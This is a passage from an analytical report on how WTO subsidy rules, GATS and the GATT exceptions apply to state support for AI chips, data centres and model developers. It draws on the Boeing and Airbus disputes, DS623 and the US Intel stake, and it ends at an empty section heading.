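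Not all of this money is a subsidy. The Emirati investment may earn a normal commercial return, and the American government received Intel shares for its money, so whether Intel gained anything depends on the price the government paid. Some support is also hard to assign to a layer. For example, Fetzer and colleagues mention the France 2030 programme, which spreads €54 billion across many sectors.

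Subsidy law is strongest at the two ends of this chain because chips and robots cross borders as products, with prices and customs records that a complaining government can use. Much of the largest support in the table goes to chips, so the law reaches a good part of what governments spend on the AI industry. It is weaker in the middle, where firms rent out computing power and sell access to models. A foreign chipmaker that loses sales to a subsidised factory can ask its government to act under the SCM Agreement, but a foreign model developer that loses sales to a subsidised rival can usually rely only on the GATS, unless it operates in the EU, where the Foreign Subsidies Regulation covers services.

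The same support can benefit goods or services, depending on what the recipient sells. Cheap state electricity lowers the cost of a product when it goes to a chip factory, but the cost of a service when it goes to a data centre that rents out computing. In the second case, the SCM harm tests have no product to apply to.

### How support for a service can reach a product

Support can count against a product even if it was given for something else, such as research. In the Boeing case, government money for research counted because it had helped the company launch an aircraft. A complaining government could use the same reasoning if a state paid for AI research and the recipient used the results in a car or robot that it exports.

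If support goes to a whole company, officials normally spread it over everything the company sells. Suppose a firm with €1 billion of hardware sales and €3 billion of online sales receives a general grant of €100 million. Hardware makes up a quarter of its sales, so officials attribute €25 million of the grant to hardware, equal to 2.5% of hardware sales. The other €75 million supports services and is not counted. Support tied to one line of business counts only for that line. A government could therefore reduce its exposure by tying money to online services, but investigators would look at how the firm used the money.

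Subsidies can also pass from one firm to another through cheaper inputs. A subsidised chip factory may sell chips below the market price to a server maker, whose servers then cost less. In a dispute over Canadian lumber, the Appellate Body held in 2004 that when unrelated firms bargain at arm's length, investigators must show that the buyer received some of the benefit rather than assume it. If one company makes both the chips and the servers, the money stays within the firm and investigators don't have to show this, so a national champion that does everything itself is easier to challenge.

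The route fails when the final output is a service. Suppose the subsidised chips go to a model developer, which uses the savings to offer cheaper online access. Foreign chipmakers can still complain about the chips, but foreign model developers, who may be the ones losing customers, have no goods on which to base a complaint.

If the developer's customer makes robots, there is again a physical product, and a rival robot maker's government could in theory trace the subsidy from the chips through the model to the robot. It would need evidence of prices at each step. Most developers sell access to foreign and domestic manufacturers on similar terms, so the rival could often buy the same cheap model, which makes it hard to attribute its lost sales to the subsidy. The case would be stronger if the state or the developer gave domestic manufacturers a special price.

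### Sorting the sample package

The €2 billion loan resembles launch aid, but it is among the hardest measures to challenge under the rules that launch aid violated, because it finances a model that the firm will sell online. The SCM harm tests would apply only if the loan also benefited the firm's servers, for example because it sells them with the new model installed. A foreign-owned developer established in the country might claim equal access to such loans under the GATS, but a reservation like the American or European one for research and development would probably defeat the claim.

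The rules reach the €1 billion share purchase more easily because the firm can spend the money on anything. Part of any advantage from the purchase is therefore attributable to the firm's €1 billion a year of server exports.

Which rules apply to the €500 million of computing time depends on how the firm uses it. Training a model for online sale keeps the support within the services rules, while designing the next server chip would connect it to an exported product. The firm's usage records would be the best evidence, but a foreign government would have trouble getting them.

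The €300 million contract is the measure least exposed to challenge under either treaty. The ministries are buying services for their own use, and Article XIII of the GATS exempts such purchases from national treatment. Some governments have accepted a separate WTO agreement on public procurement, which might require them to let foreign bidders compete.

The SCM Agreement clearly covers the €200 million chip bonus, even if the firm's data centre only runs online services, because the bonus depends on the firm choosing domestic chips over imported ones, and chips are goods. The smallest measure in the package therefore has the clearest legal problem at this stage.

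## Testing whether the support is a subsidy

To bring a measure under the SCM Agreement's limits, the complaining government has to prove a financial contribution, a benefit and specificity, and its case fails if any one is unproven.

### Which transactions count

Article 1 of the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* covers "a financial contribution by a government or any public body". It lists these forms:

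- direct transfers of funds, such as grants, loans and share purchases, and potential transfers, such as loan guarantees
- "government revenue that is otherwise due" but that the government does not collect
- goods or services that the government supplies, except general infrastructure
- goods that the government buys

Article 1 also covers support given through an intermediary, such as when the state pays into a funding mechanism or entrusts or directs a private body to provide the support.

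A loan guarantee counts as a financial contribution from the day the government gives it, even if the firm repays its lenders and the state never pays anything. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of federal guarantees for the borrowing that pays for its chips, which would have qualified, but then said the company was not seeking one.

Tax relief has to be compared with how the government taxes similar firms, because that comparison determines whether revenue is "otherwise due." Washington State used to tax most manufacturers at 0.484% of their revenue and aircraft makers at 0.2904%, and the difference was revenue forgone. Whether infrastructure counts as general depends on who uses it, so a public road is outside the list, but a state supercomputer that reserves time for one company is on it.

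Some of the most valuable help a government can give an AI developer involves no financial contribution. A copyright exception that lets developers train models on books without paying may be worth more than any grant, but the government neither spends money nor forgoes revenue. In 2001, a WTO panel held that export restrictions are not a financial contribution either, even though they can make a material cheaper at home by keeping it in the country. Limits on chip exports would probably be treated the same way.

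### The puzzle of purchased services

Article 1 covers both goods and services when a government supplies them, but only goods when it buys them. Since governments mostly buy services from AI developers, it matters a lot whether the drafters left out purchases of services deliberately. The Boeing case raised this question, but the adjudicators never settled it.

*Article 21.5 DSU Appellate Body Report United States—Measures Affecting Trade in Large* (Hillman and Reynolds, 2020) describes three kinds of agreement under which Boeing did research for the US government. Under its contracts, NASA paid for aeronautics research and gave Boeing access to NASA's facilities and staff. The Pentagon shared project costs with Boeing under "assistance instruments" and bought military research under procurement contracts. In all three cases, Boeing kept the patents and the government got a free licence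 for its own purposes. The Pentagon had unlimited rights to data from procurement contracts, but Boeing could negotiate a period of exclusive use for data produced under the assistance instruments.

The original panel read Article 1 as "an exhaustive, closed list" (quoted in Mondaq, 2011) and concluded that purchases of services fall outside it. The panel treated the NASA contracts and the assistance instruments as direct transfers of funds because Boeing was the main beneficiary of the research, but it treated the procurement contracts as purchases of services, and therefore not subsidies, because the main beneficiary was the Pentagon.

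The Appellate Body rejected that test in 2012. It found the NASA contracts and the assistance instruments "akin to a species of joint venture", because both sides contributed resources and shared the results. It compared the government's payments to buying shares, which Article 1 does cover. It therefore saw no need to decide whether purchases of services fall outside the list, and it declared the panel's answer moot, which left the status of the procurement contracts unresolved.

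The EU challenged the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing again in the compliance round. The new panel also saw them as purchases of services, since the Pentagon paid Boeing's costs plus a fee and bore most of the risk. It also found that the EU had not shown a benefit. In 2019 the Appellate Body faulted the panel for not properly weighing evidence that Boeing had used the results in airliners, but said it lacked the facts to decide the question itself. After fifteen years of litigation, the WTO has still not settled whether these contracts were subsidies, and Hillman and Reynolds call this a failure of its dispute system.

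The evidence on Boeing's civil use of the research was mixed. The United States said that fewer than 1% of the contracts led to a patentable invention that might apply to airliners. Hillman and Reynolds cite patent data for 2002 to 2011 in which only about 1.2% of Boeing's filings had military or mixed uses. But 128 of Boeing's 172 citations to such patents appeared in civilian applications. Both sides could be right, because a few military inventions can be very useful to a civil business.

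Neven and Sykes, in *United States Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft (Second Complaint)*, consider the argument about financial contribution a distraction. They see the core issue as whether the money, access to facilities and patent rights together overpaid Boeing for its work. They are probably right about the economics, since a government that pays a fair price gives nothing away, whatever the contract is called. But the treaty makes financial contribution a separate test, so a respondent can win on that test even if it paid far too much.

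The terms of an AI contract matter more than its title. A ministry that pays a developer for access to an existing model is buying a service, which is probably outside Article 1 on the panel's reading, though no binding ruling confirms it. If the ministry instead pays the developer to build a new model, lends it staff and computers, and lets it sell the result commercially, the deal looks much more like the NASA contracts. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes of frontier AI for military and administrative use. The agreement was of a flexible type, outside the ordinary procurement rules, that lets the parties bargain over intellectual property. Its classification would depend on who shares the costs, who picks the research topics and who may sell the results.

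A government can make its support less likely to count as a subsidy by asking for more in return. After losing on the NASA contracts and assistance instruments, the United States widened its free licence to cover commercial as well as government use. The EU objected that a government that doesn't build airliners would never use such a right, and the compliance panel held that the change did not withdraw the subsidy. Hillman and Reynolds suggest letting agencies bargain over intellectual property as a private research partner would. For an AI contract, a royalty on the developer's commercial sales would be more convincing than a licence the state has no plan to use.

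### When a bank or fund counts as the government

Much of China's support for technology firms comes from state banks and investment funds, so a complainant has to show that these are public bodies. The leading case is DS379, in which China challenged American countervailing duties on steel pipe, tyres and woven sacks. US officials had treated state-owned suppliers of steel and rubber as public bodies mainly because the state owned most of their shares. In March 2011 the Appellate Body held that majority ownership was not enough and that a public body must be an entity that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority".

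The United States still won on China's state-owned commercial banks. Its officials had gathered more evidence about them, including a Chinese law requiring banks to lend under the guidance of state industrial policy.

Later cases tightened the test in one respect and loosened it in another. In 2014 the Appellate Body rejected an American finding about an Indian iron-ore miner because the finding relied on the state's shareholding and its power to appoint directors. In 2019, in another case involving China, it held that a complainant need not connect the entity's governmental authority to the particular sale or loan in dispute. The United States has long argued that state control should be enough, and in January 2020 the EU and Japan joined it in criticising the Appellate Body's test.

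China's guidance funds invest state money in industries the government wants to build, usually alongside other state-owned and private investors. The national chip fund of 344 billion yuan is a strong candidate for a public body. The finance ministry is its largest shareholder, the big state banks hold much of the rest, and its purpose is to build up a Chinese chip industry. Either side in a dispute could cite the rules China's State Council issued in January 2025, which stress the policy role of government funds but also direct them to operate on market principles.

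Local funds are harder to classify because many take minority stakes in smaller funds that private managers run, and a private manager who picks AI start-ups for profit doesn't seem to be part of the state. A complainant could instead treat the government's payment into the fund as the financial contribution. It could also argue that the state directed the manager, but in a dispute over Korean memory chips the Appellate Body held in 2005 that mere encouragement isn't direction. To prove direction, the complainant would need documents that few private managers publish.

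### How to measure the benefit

Adjudicators use the market comparisons in Article 14 to decide whether "a benefit is thereby conferred". The article formally applies to countervailing duties, but WTO panels also use it as a guide in other subsidy cases.

| Support | There is a benefit if |
|---|---|
| Shares | the investment is inconsistent with the "usual investment practice" of private investors in the country |
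| Loan | the firm pays less than on "a comparable commercial loan which the firm could actually obtain on the market" |
| Guarantee | the firm pays less than it would on a loan without the guarantee, after adjusting for fees |
| Goods or services supplied | the firm pays "less than adequate remuneration", judged by market conditions in the country |
| Goods purchased | the government pays more than adequate remuneration |

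Suppose a state guarantee cuts a developer's interest rate from 11% to 7% on a €1 billion loan, and the state charges a 1% fee. The firm saves €40 million a year in interest, pays €10 million for the guarantee and keeps a benefit of €30 million.

Comparing state support with market terms is difficult where the state dominates the market. If state banks set the going rate, a cheap loan from one of them looks normal. In DS379, the Appellate Body accepted that American officials could reject Chinese interest rates as a benchmark for this reason. Using a benchmark from outside the country will often produce a larger subsidy estimate, so parties also dispute which benchmark to use.

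### Building a market rate for launch aid

The panel described launch aid as "unsecured loans granted to Airbus on back-loaded and success dependent repayment terms", in a passage reproduced in *Panel Report Answers to the WTO Dispute's Key Questions About Airbus Subsidies* (2010). No bank offers a contract quite like this, so the adjudicators had to construct a price for it.

The WTO's 2018 appeal report on the A350 loans describes how the panel measured the benefit to Airbus. The panel first estimated the return each government could expect from its contract. It then estimated the return a private lender would have demanded, by taking Airbus's general borrowing rate and adding a premium for the risk of the particular aircraft. The benefit is the gap between the two returns. The public version of the report redacts all the rates.

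The general borrowing rate came from a bond issued by EADS, then Airbus's parent company, but the two sides disagreed over which dates to use for its yield. The EU's expert, Robert Whitelaw, averaged the yield over the months in which the four governments signed their contracts. The panel rejected this because the average included market data from after three of the four signings, which could not show what a lender would have offered earlier. It instead used the average yields for the month and the six months before each contract. On appeal, the EU argued for the yield on the day of signing, but the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that parties to a complex loan may settle the rate before they sign.

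The premium for project risk was the harder part. In the original case, European governments had proposed a benchmark based on Airbus's risk-sharing suppliers, which pay part of an aircraft's development cost and earn a return if it sells. USTR objected that such suppliers have "peculiar incentives". A supplier may accept a low return on its investment because it also wins the work of making the parts. The dispute made little difference for the older A300 and A310, whose loans were interest-free. USTR's *Executive Summary of the U.S. Second Written Submission* (2007) argued that the loans for later models, including the A380, were also below market on either side's figures.

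For the A350, the United States proposed two premiums. The panel rejected one because nobody had shown that it suited even the A380. The other was the figure that Whitelaw himself had put forward for the A380 in the original case, and the panel had to decide whether the two aircraft were similarly risky. It looked at four kinds of risk:

- *Development.* The A350 used newer materials, relied more on outside suppliers and had a tight schedule, so the panel rated this risk at least as high as the A380's.
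- *Sales.* The A380 depended on whether a large enough market for giant aircraft existed at all. The A350 was entering a known market that already had strong competitors. The panel thought these risks different in kind but similar in size.
- *Lenders' caution.* The United States said that lenders demanded more after the 2008 financial crisis, but it had not supplied the data to prove it.
- *Contract terms.* Some A350 loans protected the governments if Airbus missed its deliveries. The panel noted that some earlier loans had similar protection.

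The panel applied the A380 premium to all four loans. The EU argued that the panel should have looked first at the closest private deals, such as the A350's own supplier contracts. The United States replied that the EU had never submitted those contracts or proposed its own premium. The finding that the loans were subsidies stood on appeal.

The EU's objection was sound in principle, since the risk premium on a loan for one aircraft only roughly measures the risk of another. But the EU and Airbus were best placed to supply a better figure. A government that lends to an AI developer should expect the same treatment, so it should collect evidence of private offers before it signs the loan.

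### Benefits in the sample package

On the sample loan, which resembles launch aid, the firm pays 3% interest where a private lender would charge 11%. It saves 8 percentage points on €2 billion, or €160 million, in the first year.

The two sides would argue mainly over the 11% rate. Suppose it consists of a general borrowing rate of 6% and a premium of 5 points for the risk that the model fails. The first-year benefit would fall to €100 million if the government persuaded a panel that a 2-point premium is enough, and rise to €220 million if the complainant persuaded it that the premium should be 8 points. Few lenders finance a single AI model, so neither side would have many private deals to cite. Loans secured on chips or data centres are more common but much safer for the lender.

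| Measure | Market comparison | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 11% interest instead of 3% | €160 million in the first year |
| Share purchase | 10 million shares worth €80 each, bought for €1 billion | €200 million |
| Computing time | €500 million at commercial prices, supplied free | €500 million |
| Contract | the price other customers pay for the same services | none if the ministries pay that price |
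| Chip bonus | no private investor gives money away | €200 million |

The first-year benefit is therefore about €1.06 billion, roughly a quarter of the package's face value, and the loan adds more each year it is outstanding. The contract is safe from being classed as a subsidy because it is a purchase of services, and it may also carry no benefit.

The figure for the shares assumes that private investors would have bought another €1 billion of them at €80. If they had bought only a few million euros' worth and wanted no more, a complainant could argue that no private investor would have made an investment of this size, and that the benefit was therefore much closer to the full €1 billion.

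### The Intel shares and the choice of benchmark

The same argument arises over the US government's stake in Intel. On 22 August 2025 the government agreed to take 433.3 million new Intel shares, just under 10% of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was grant money that the government had awarded under the 2022 chip law but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure military chips.

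| Benchmark | Value of the shares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closing price on the day, $24.80 | $10.7 billion | No benefit: Intel gave up $1.9 billion more than it got |
| Price that the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed four days earlier, $23 | $10.0 billion | No benefit: Intel gave up $1.1 billion more than it got |
| Market price in early August, about $20 | $8.7 billion | Benefit of about $0.2 billion |
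| No private investor would have made the deal | not relevant | Benefit of up to $8.9 billion |

Using the early August price as the benchmark has some logic. Press reports of a government stake pushed the shares up in mid-August, so later prices, including the one SoftBank agreed to, may reflect the expected support. A complainant would argue that a benchmark should not include the effect of the subsidy it is used to measure.

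The claim that no private investor would have made the deal rests on Intel's condition. Intel lost almost $19 billion in 2024, and a cautious investor might not have put in $8.9 billion at any price close to the market's. SoftBank's $2 billion investment is evidence against this, though it was much smaller. In September Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion at $23.28 a share, but that came after the government's deal and may have depended on it. The A350 panel's objection to later market data would apply here too. For the same reason, the large rise in Intel's shares since then does not prove that the original price was fair.

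A complainant could also base its case on the original grants. The government asked for no shares when it awarded the money in 2024, and the full amount of a grant counts as a benefit. On that view, the shares were a later repayment of a subsidy, and the question would be how much of it they repaid.

The SoftBank price seems the best benchmark, because it is what a private investor agreed to pay for new Intel shares in the same week. On that basis the share deal was not a subsidy, since the US government paid less per share than SoftBank. The $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received is easier to challenge.

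### Who the support is for

Article 2 treats a subsidy as specific if the law or the granting authority explicitly limits it to certain firms or industries. All five measures in the sample package meet this test, since the government designed them for one firm. The chip bonus would count as specific even if it failed the test, because Article 2 treats every prohibited subsidy as specific.

Support limited to one sector is also specific, so grants for chip factories count even if any chipmaker can apply. A tax credit for research in every industry normally isn't specific, though AI developers may claim a lot of it. The treaty sets no number of industries at which support becomes general. A WTO panel in the American cotton dispute said a subsidy stops being specific when it is broadly available throughout the economy, which leaves much room for argument. A national scheme for firms in one designated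 region is also specific, so special zones for data centres don't avoid the rule.

A government can avoid specificity in law by setting objective criteria in a public document and automatically paying everyone who meets them. A footnote requires the criteria to be neutral and economic in nature, such as the number of employees. It is less clear that a rule based on passing AI safety tests would qualify.

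Even then, a scheme may be specific in fact. Article 2 lists four signs of this: only a limited number of firms use the scheme, certain firms are its main users, certain firms get disproportionately large amounts, or officials use their discretion to favour some applicants. Adjudicators must also consider how diverse the economy is and how long the scheme has run. In the Boeing case, many businesses could get tax relief linked to bonds from the city of Wichita, but the original panel found the relief specific because Boeing and a supplier that had taken over its Wichita plant received so much of it. The compliance panel looked only at later years and found the relief no longer specific, and the EU appealed that finding.

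### Testing an open computing-voucher scheme

Suppose that a government spends €100 million a year on vouchers for computing time, and that the scheme names no firm or industry.

In one version, every company with fewer than 250 employees can get a €10,000 voucher on request, and 10,000 companies receive one, from accountants to machine-tool makers. This is about as safe as a scheme can be, because the treaty itself gives number of employees as an example of an objective criterion, and officials don't choose who gets the money.

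In another version, the state pays half of any company's computing bill until the budget runs out. Five thousand companies claim, but three AI developers receive €80 million of the €100 million. The government would argue that the developers got more because they bought more computing. The Appellate Body's approach in the 2012 Boeing appeal supports this argument. It compared a subsidy's actual distribution with the distribution its eligibility rules would be expected to produce. By that test, the three developers' share isn't disproportionate if they also account for 80% of the computing that companies bought. But they are still the scheme's main users, which is a separate sign of specificity. In a large and varied economy, a panel would probably find the scheme specific.

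In a third version, experts choose the best proposals. This may be the most sensible use of public money, but it is also the easiest to challenge, because the treaty directs adjudicators to look at how often officials refuse applications and why. Written scoring rules and published reasons would help defend it, as would a track record of several years, since a new scheme often has few users because other firms have not heard of it.

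The government could fix the half-price scheme by capping support at €1 million per company. The three developers would then get at most €3 million in total, or 3% of the budget, and the scheme would probably pass. But €1 million of computing would do very little for a company trying to build a frontier model.

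## Checking for banned conditions and available exceptions

Once a measure counts as a subsidy, the next step is to check whether it depends on exporting or on using domestic goods over imported ones, the two conditions that Article 3 of the SCM Agreement bans.

The ban applies even if the condition is only "one of several other conditions". A government could require a subsidized AI developer to train apprentices, publish research and pass safety tests, and the subsidy would still be illegal if the developer also had to buy local chips.

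### Export conditions that nobody wrote down

Few governments still write an export quota into a subsidy contract, so the ban also covers export conditions that exist in fact. A footnote to Article 3 defines these as subsidies tied to "actual or anticipated exportation". Under the same footnote, a subsidy does not become an export subsidy merely because the recipient exports.

A WTO panel found that Australia's grant to the leather maker Howe was a banned export subsidy. The grant contract set sales targets, and the Australian market was far too small for Howe to meet them there, so the panel treated them as export targets.

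The panel in DS316 took a similar view of the German, Spanish and British loans for the A380, because Airbus would repay them from sales and the governments knew that most of the aircraft would have to go to foreign airlines. The Appellate Body reversed this finding in 2011 because a government that expects exports has not necessarily made them a condition. It asked whether the subsidy gives the recipient an incentive to export more than it would under market conditions. Adjudicators test this by comparing the expected mix of foreign and domestic sales with the mix the firm would have had without the subsidy.

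In the Appellate Body's example, a firm that exports two of every five units receives money to make five more. There is a sign that the subsidy is tied to exports if the government expects the firm to export at least three of the new five, but not if it expects two. The Appellate Body did not have the figures to apply this test to the A380, so the American claim failed.

The panel's approach would have put at risk almost any loan to a small-country firm that makes a product for the world market. The newer test is fairer to such firms but much harder for a complainant to meet, since it has to show what the recipient would have sold without the money. The test also favours established exporters, because a national champion that already sells 90% of its output abroad has little room to raise that share, so a very large subsidy can be allowed.

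### Requiring production at home is not requiring domestic inputs

The Appellate Body held in 2000, in a case about Canadian car subsidies, that the ban on domestic-goods conditions covers conditions that exist in fact as well as those written into law. DS487, an EU complaint about Boeing's 777X, made the scope of this rule clearer.

In November 2013 Washington State extended its aerospace tax breaks to 2040, at an estimated cost of $8.7 billion, to persuade Boeing to build the 777X there. The extension took effect only if Boeing located production of the aircraft, including its wings and fuselage, in the state. If Boeing later moved any final assembly or wing assembly elsewhere, it would lose the reduced business tax rate on that aircraft.

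A panel found in November 2016 that this second condition was a banned domestic-goods subsidy. It reasoned that Boeing would lose the lower tax rate if it bought finished wings from abroad, so in effect the rate depended on American wings.

The Appellate Body reversed the finding in September 2017. It held that the condition concerned where Boeing did its assembly, while Article 3 concerns which goods the recipient uses. A company that makes wings at home will probably put them on its aircraft, but that does not mean it is required to choose domestic goods over imported ones.

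As a result, a government may pay a company to build a data centre or chip factory on its territory, but may not pay it to use local chips in the data centre. Other governments can still complain about the permitted subsidies if they can prove harm. The distinction is small for a company that makes its own inputs, since requiring it to make chips domestically can have nearly the same result as requiring it to use domestic chips. But it gives governments a fairly clear rule for drafting subsidies, and a broader ban would have covered most subsidies for factories.

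### The American clean energy credits

The main recent case on domestic inputs is DS623, which China brought in March 2024 against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 US climate and industrial law. The panel issued its report on 30 January 2026.

The problem was the bonus for domestic content, not the credits themselves. The basic investment credit for a renewable energy project is 6% of its cost, or 30% if the builders pay prevailing wages and train apprentices, according to USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2025). The bonus, which China attacked, added a further 10 percentage points, as Galbraith and Wu (2026) explain in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*. To get it, a project had to use only American structural steel and iron, and a minimum share of its manufactured components, such as solar panels and batteries, also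 had to be American. That share started at 40% and was due to rise to 55%.

A $100 million solar farm that met the wage rules could therefore claim $30 million with Chinese steel, or $40 million with American steel and enough American components, and only the extra $10 million was banned.

Although the United States did not contest the violations, the panel applied the definition of a subsidy to each way of using the credit. Some owners sell their credits to other taxpayers for cash. Zhou (2026), in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, reports that the panel found a subsidy there too, because the law would inevitably move value from the treasury to the seller. A government that funds AI data centres through tradable tax credits could expect the same finding.

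China had also challenged a tax credit for electric cars, but it dropped that claim in October 2025 after Congress ended the credit. The credit required a minimum share of battery minerals from the United States or its free trade partners, and a minimum share of battery components from North America. USTR argued that a carmaker could meet both rules without using any American goods, so the credit was not conditional on using them. China argued that a condition is illegal if using domestic goods is one way of meeting it. Dropping the claim left that question open.

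The American reading seems stronger, since nobody has to use domestic goods if imports also qualify. But favouring imports from some countries over others conflicts with a separate duty to treat trading partners equally under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's basic treaty on goods. Governments that want their AI developers to buy chips only from home or from allies would face both questions.

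### Why the public morals defence failed

Article XX of the GATT lists general exceptions that can excuse a breach of the treaty, including measures to protect public morals, human health and exhaustible natural resources. The United States relied only on the public morals exception. It had to show that it designed the bonus to protect public morals, that the bonus was necessary for that purpose, and that the bonus did not discriminate arbitrarily or act as a disguised restriction on trade.

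The United States argued that China had come to dominate clean energy through state-directed investment, forced technology transfer, forced labour and theft of trade secrets, and that this offended American standards of right and wrong. China accepted that norms against forced labour and theft count as public morals. The panel rejected the other two morals the United States invoked, which concerned unfair competition and coercion. American antitrust law forbids specific acts such as monopolisation, and the panel found no good explanation of why a foreign state's decision to target an industry was the same kind of wrong. The United States also never defined the moral concerning coercion clearly enough.

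The United States told the panel that its system "specifically prohibits targeting of global dominance". *Questions and Responses in DS623 on Non-Market Policies* (2025), a blog post, reproduces this answer and questions in what sense the United States was not pursuing dominance itself. China submitted American executive orders that call for dominance in energy and AI, along with the 2022 chip law. According to Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, this evidence made the panel doubt that Americans share a "broad and unitary public moral" against non-market conduct of every kind. The United States asked the panel to reconsider the passage expressing this doubt, but the panel kept it.

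The remark concerned only what the United States could credibly call immoral. It did not make American AI policy illegal, since nobody had asked the panel to judge that policy. USTR (2026) called it "absurd" to question whether the country cares about fair competition in its own market. But a government that publicly sets out to dominate AI will find it hard to argue later that another country's attempt to do so is immoral.

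The panel next asked whether lawmakers had designed the bonus to protect any of these morals, and it looked first at the legislative record. The statute and its regulations do not mention public morals. Naidu reports that the panel found that the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and senators had spoken of energy security, supply chains and manufacturing.

The structure of the bonus was just as damaging. A project built with Chinese steel still received the basic credit, so the government was subsidizing the use of goods it called morally tainted. Steel from Japan or Canada did not qualify for the bonus either, although the United States accused neither country of misconduct. Even at its strictest, the rule on manufactured products let 45% of components come from China. Galbraith and Wu quote the panel's conclusion that the steel rule "does not, and cannot, express any kind of moral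 disapprobation".

The defence therefore failed at its first step, and the panel did not consider the other two. It recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026. On 23 February the American government appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and the appeal stopped the report from becoming binding.

Naidu advises governments, especially those of developing countries, to draft their legislative records to fit the exception they plan to use. This is easy, since a minister can add a paragraph about morality to a speech. The panel's examination of the credit's structure is harder to evade. A government that truly objected to Chinese steel could have denied the whole credit to projects that used it, which would have made many of them more expensive or stopped them.

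Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, whom Naidu quotes, thinks the exceptions for health or natural resources would have been more plausible. He suspects that the Trump administration did not want to defend President Biden's climate policy. He may be right, but the structure would have caused trouble under those exceptions too. If the aim was cleaner steel, the obvious rule was a limit on emissions, which a Swedish mill could also meet.

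### Can a GATT exception excuse a banned subsidy?

Article XX of the GATT provides that "nothing in this Agreement" prevents a government from taking the measures it lists. China's main subsidy claim arose under a different treaty, the SCM Agreement. If the Article XX exceptions apply only to the GATT, the subsidy would remain banned even if a public morals defence succeeded.

*The U.S. Argument that GATT Article XX Applies to Non-GATT Goods Agreements* (2025) sets out the American case, which starts with Article 32.1 of the SCM Agreement. Under that article, governments may act against a foreign subsidy only in accordance with the GATT. A footnote preserves action under other GATT provisions, and the United States reads this as a link to the Article XX exceptions. It also argues that because the SCM Agreement elaborates on GATT rules, it would be strange if the exceptions applied to the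 basic rules but not to the detailed ones. When the panel asked about the negotiating history, the United States replied that the negotiators' lists of problems with the old subsidy rules did not include the exceptions.

Each point has a good answer. Article 32.1 limits what a government may do against another government's subsidy, so it is a weak basis for excusing its own. The WTO's agreement on investment measures has a provision applying all GATT exceptions to it, but the SCM Agreement does not. The SCM Agreement also used to have its own list of permitted subsidies, which would have been partly redundant if Article XX already applied. The negotiators' silence could mean that they took the exceptions for granted or never thought about them.

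The blog post supports the American view, though its author describes this as "a lonely case." On the text alone, the opponents seem to have the better argument. The structural argument is harder to dismiss, because without exceptions a government could ban a dangerous import on health grounds but could not pay firms to use a safer domestic substitute.

The panel does not appear to have decided whether GATT Article XX applies to the SCM Agreement. Zhou, Naidu and Fu (2026), in *簡介「美國－『降低通膨法』案」小組報告*, all describe its reasoning on the exception in detail, and none reports a ruling on that question. The panel did not need to make one because the American defence failed on its facts. No WTO adjudicator has yet excused a prohibited subsidy under a GATT exception.

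### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT may be more useful to a government that backs AI. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to traffic in arms or other military supplies, or is taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

The United States has long held that each state judges for itself whether the exception applies. In DS623, USTR argued that once a government invokes it, a panel may only record that it has done so. The words "which it considers" partly support this view.

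In 2019, a WTO panel rejected the view that a state alone decides whether the security exception applies. Ukraine had brought the case over Russian limits on road and rail traffic from Ukraine to Central Asia. According to *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note, this was the first WTO report to discuss the exception. The panel left it mostly to the state to decide what is necessary to protect its security, but held that adjudicators must check for themselves whether one of the exception's three situations exists. The state must also identify its security interests in good faith, and the measure must have a plausible connection to them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency.

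Panels ruled against the United States in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had each challenged its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the US government justified by the harm that world overcapacity did to American producers. The panels held that this overcapacity was not an emergency in international relations. In a case that month about American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong, another panel found that strained relations with China were not grave enough either. The US government rejected these rulings and appealed them to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeals, so only the Russian ruling is binding, and only between Russia and Ukraine.

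Naidu notes that the United States has since made three proposals, the latest in March 2026, for WTO members to declare the exception fully self-judging. A three-quarters majority would be enough. She fears that this would protect only powerful states' industrial policy, because smaller states could not sustain a security claim.

The legal question of whether the security exception covers subsidies is the same as for Article XX, but sceptics have one extra argument. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* points out that the WTO's treaties on services and intellectual property have their own security exceptions. The SCM Agreement has none, which suggests that the drafters added one where they wanted it. The United States responds that those two treaties stand apart from the GATT, while the SCM Agreement builds on it.

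DS623 could have tested this. The United States invoked Article XXI for a rule that denied the car credit to any vehicle with battery parts from a "foreign entity of concern", such as a company under the control of the Chinese government. But the claim ended when the credit did. Galbraith and Wu expect governments to invoke the security exception more often now that the morals defence has failed, so another panel will probably have to address the question.

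### Does military use excuse support for frontier AI?

A government defending its support for frontier AI has a stronger factual case than the United States had for steel. Armed forces already pay for work on these models, as the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI shows. The exception covers goods that supply a military "directly or indirectly", so a government can argue that it includes chips in a data centre that serves the armed forces. American export controls show that a country can lose access to advanced chips for political reasons, so it is reasonable to want a domestic supply.

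The counterargument is that the same model is also used to write marketing copy and help students with homework. If an occasional military customer were enough, almost any subsidy for software, steel or trucks would qualify for the security exception. Fear of falling behind in AI resembles the economic worries that the steel panels rejected, and the Hong Kong ruling suggests that rivalry between great powers is not by itself an emergency.

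The design of the support may matter less here than it did for public morals. The 2019 test gives a state wide freedom to decide what is necessary, so a panel might accept a chip bonus even if a ban on foreign chips would protect the country better. The government's harder task is to prove that one of the three situations exists.

If the exception covers subsidies at all, it would probably protect a requirement to use domestic chips in military systems, but probably not in commercial data centres unless relations with a particular country had nearly broken down. A rule that excluded only that country's suppliers would be easier to defend than one that excluded all foreign suppliers.

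### The chip bonus and schemes like it

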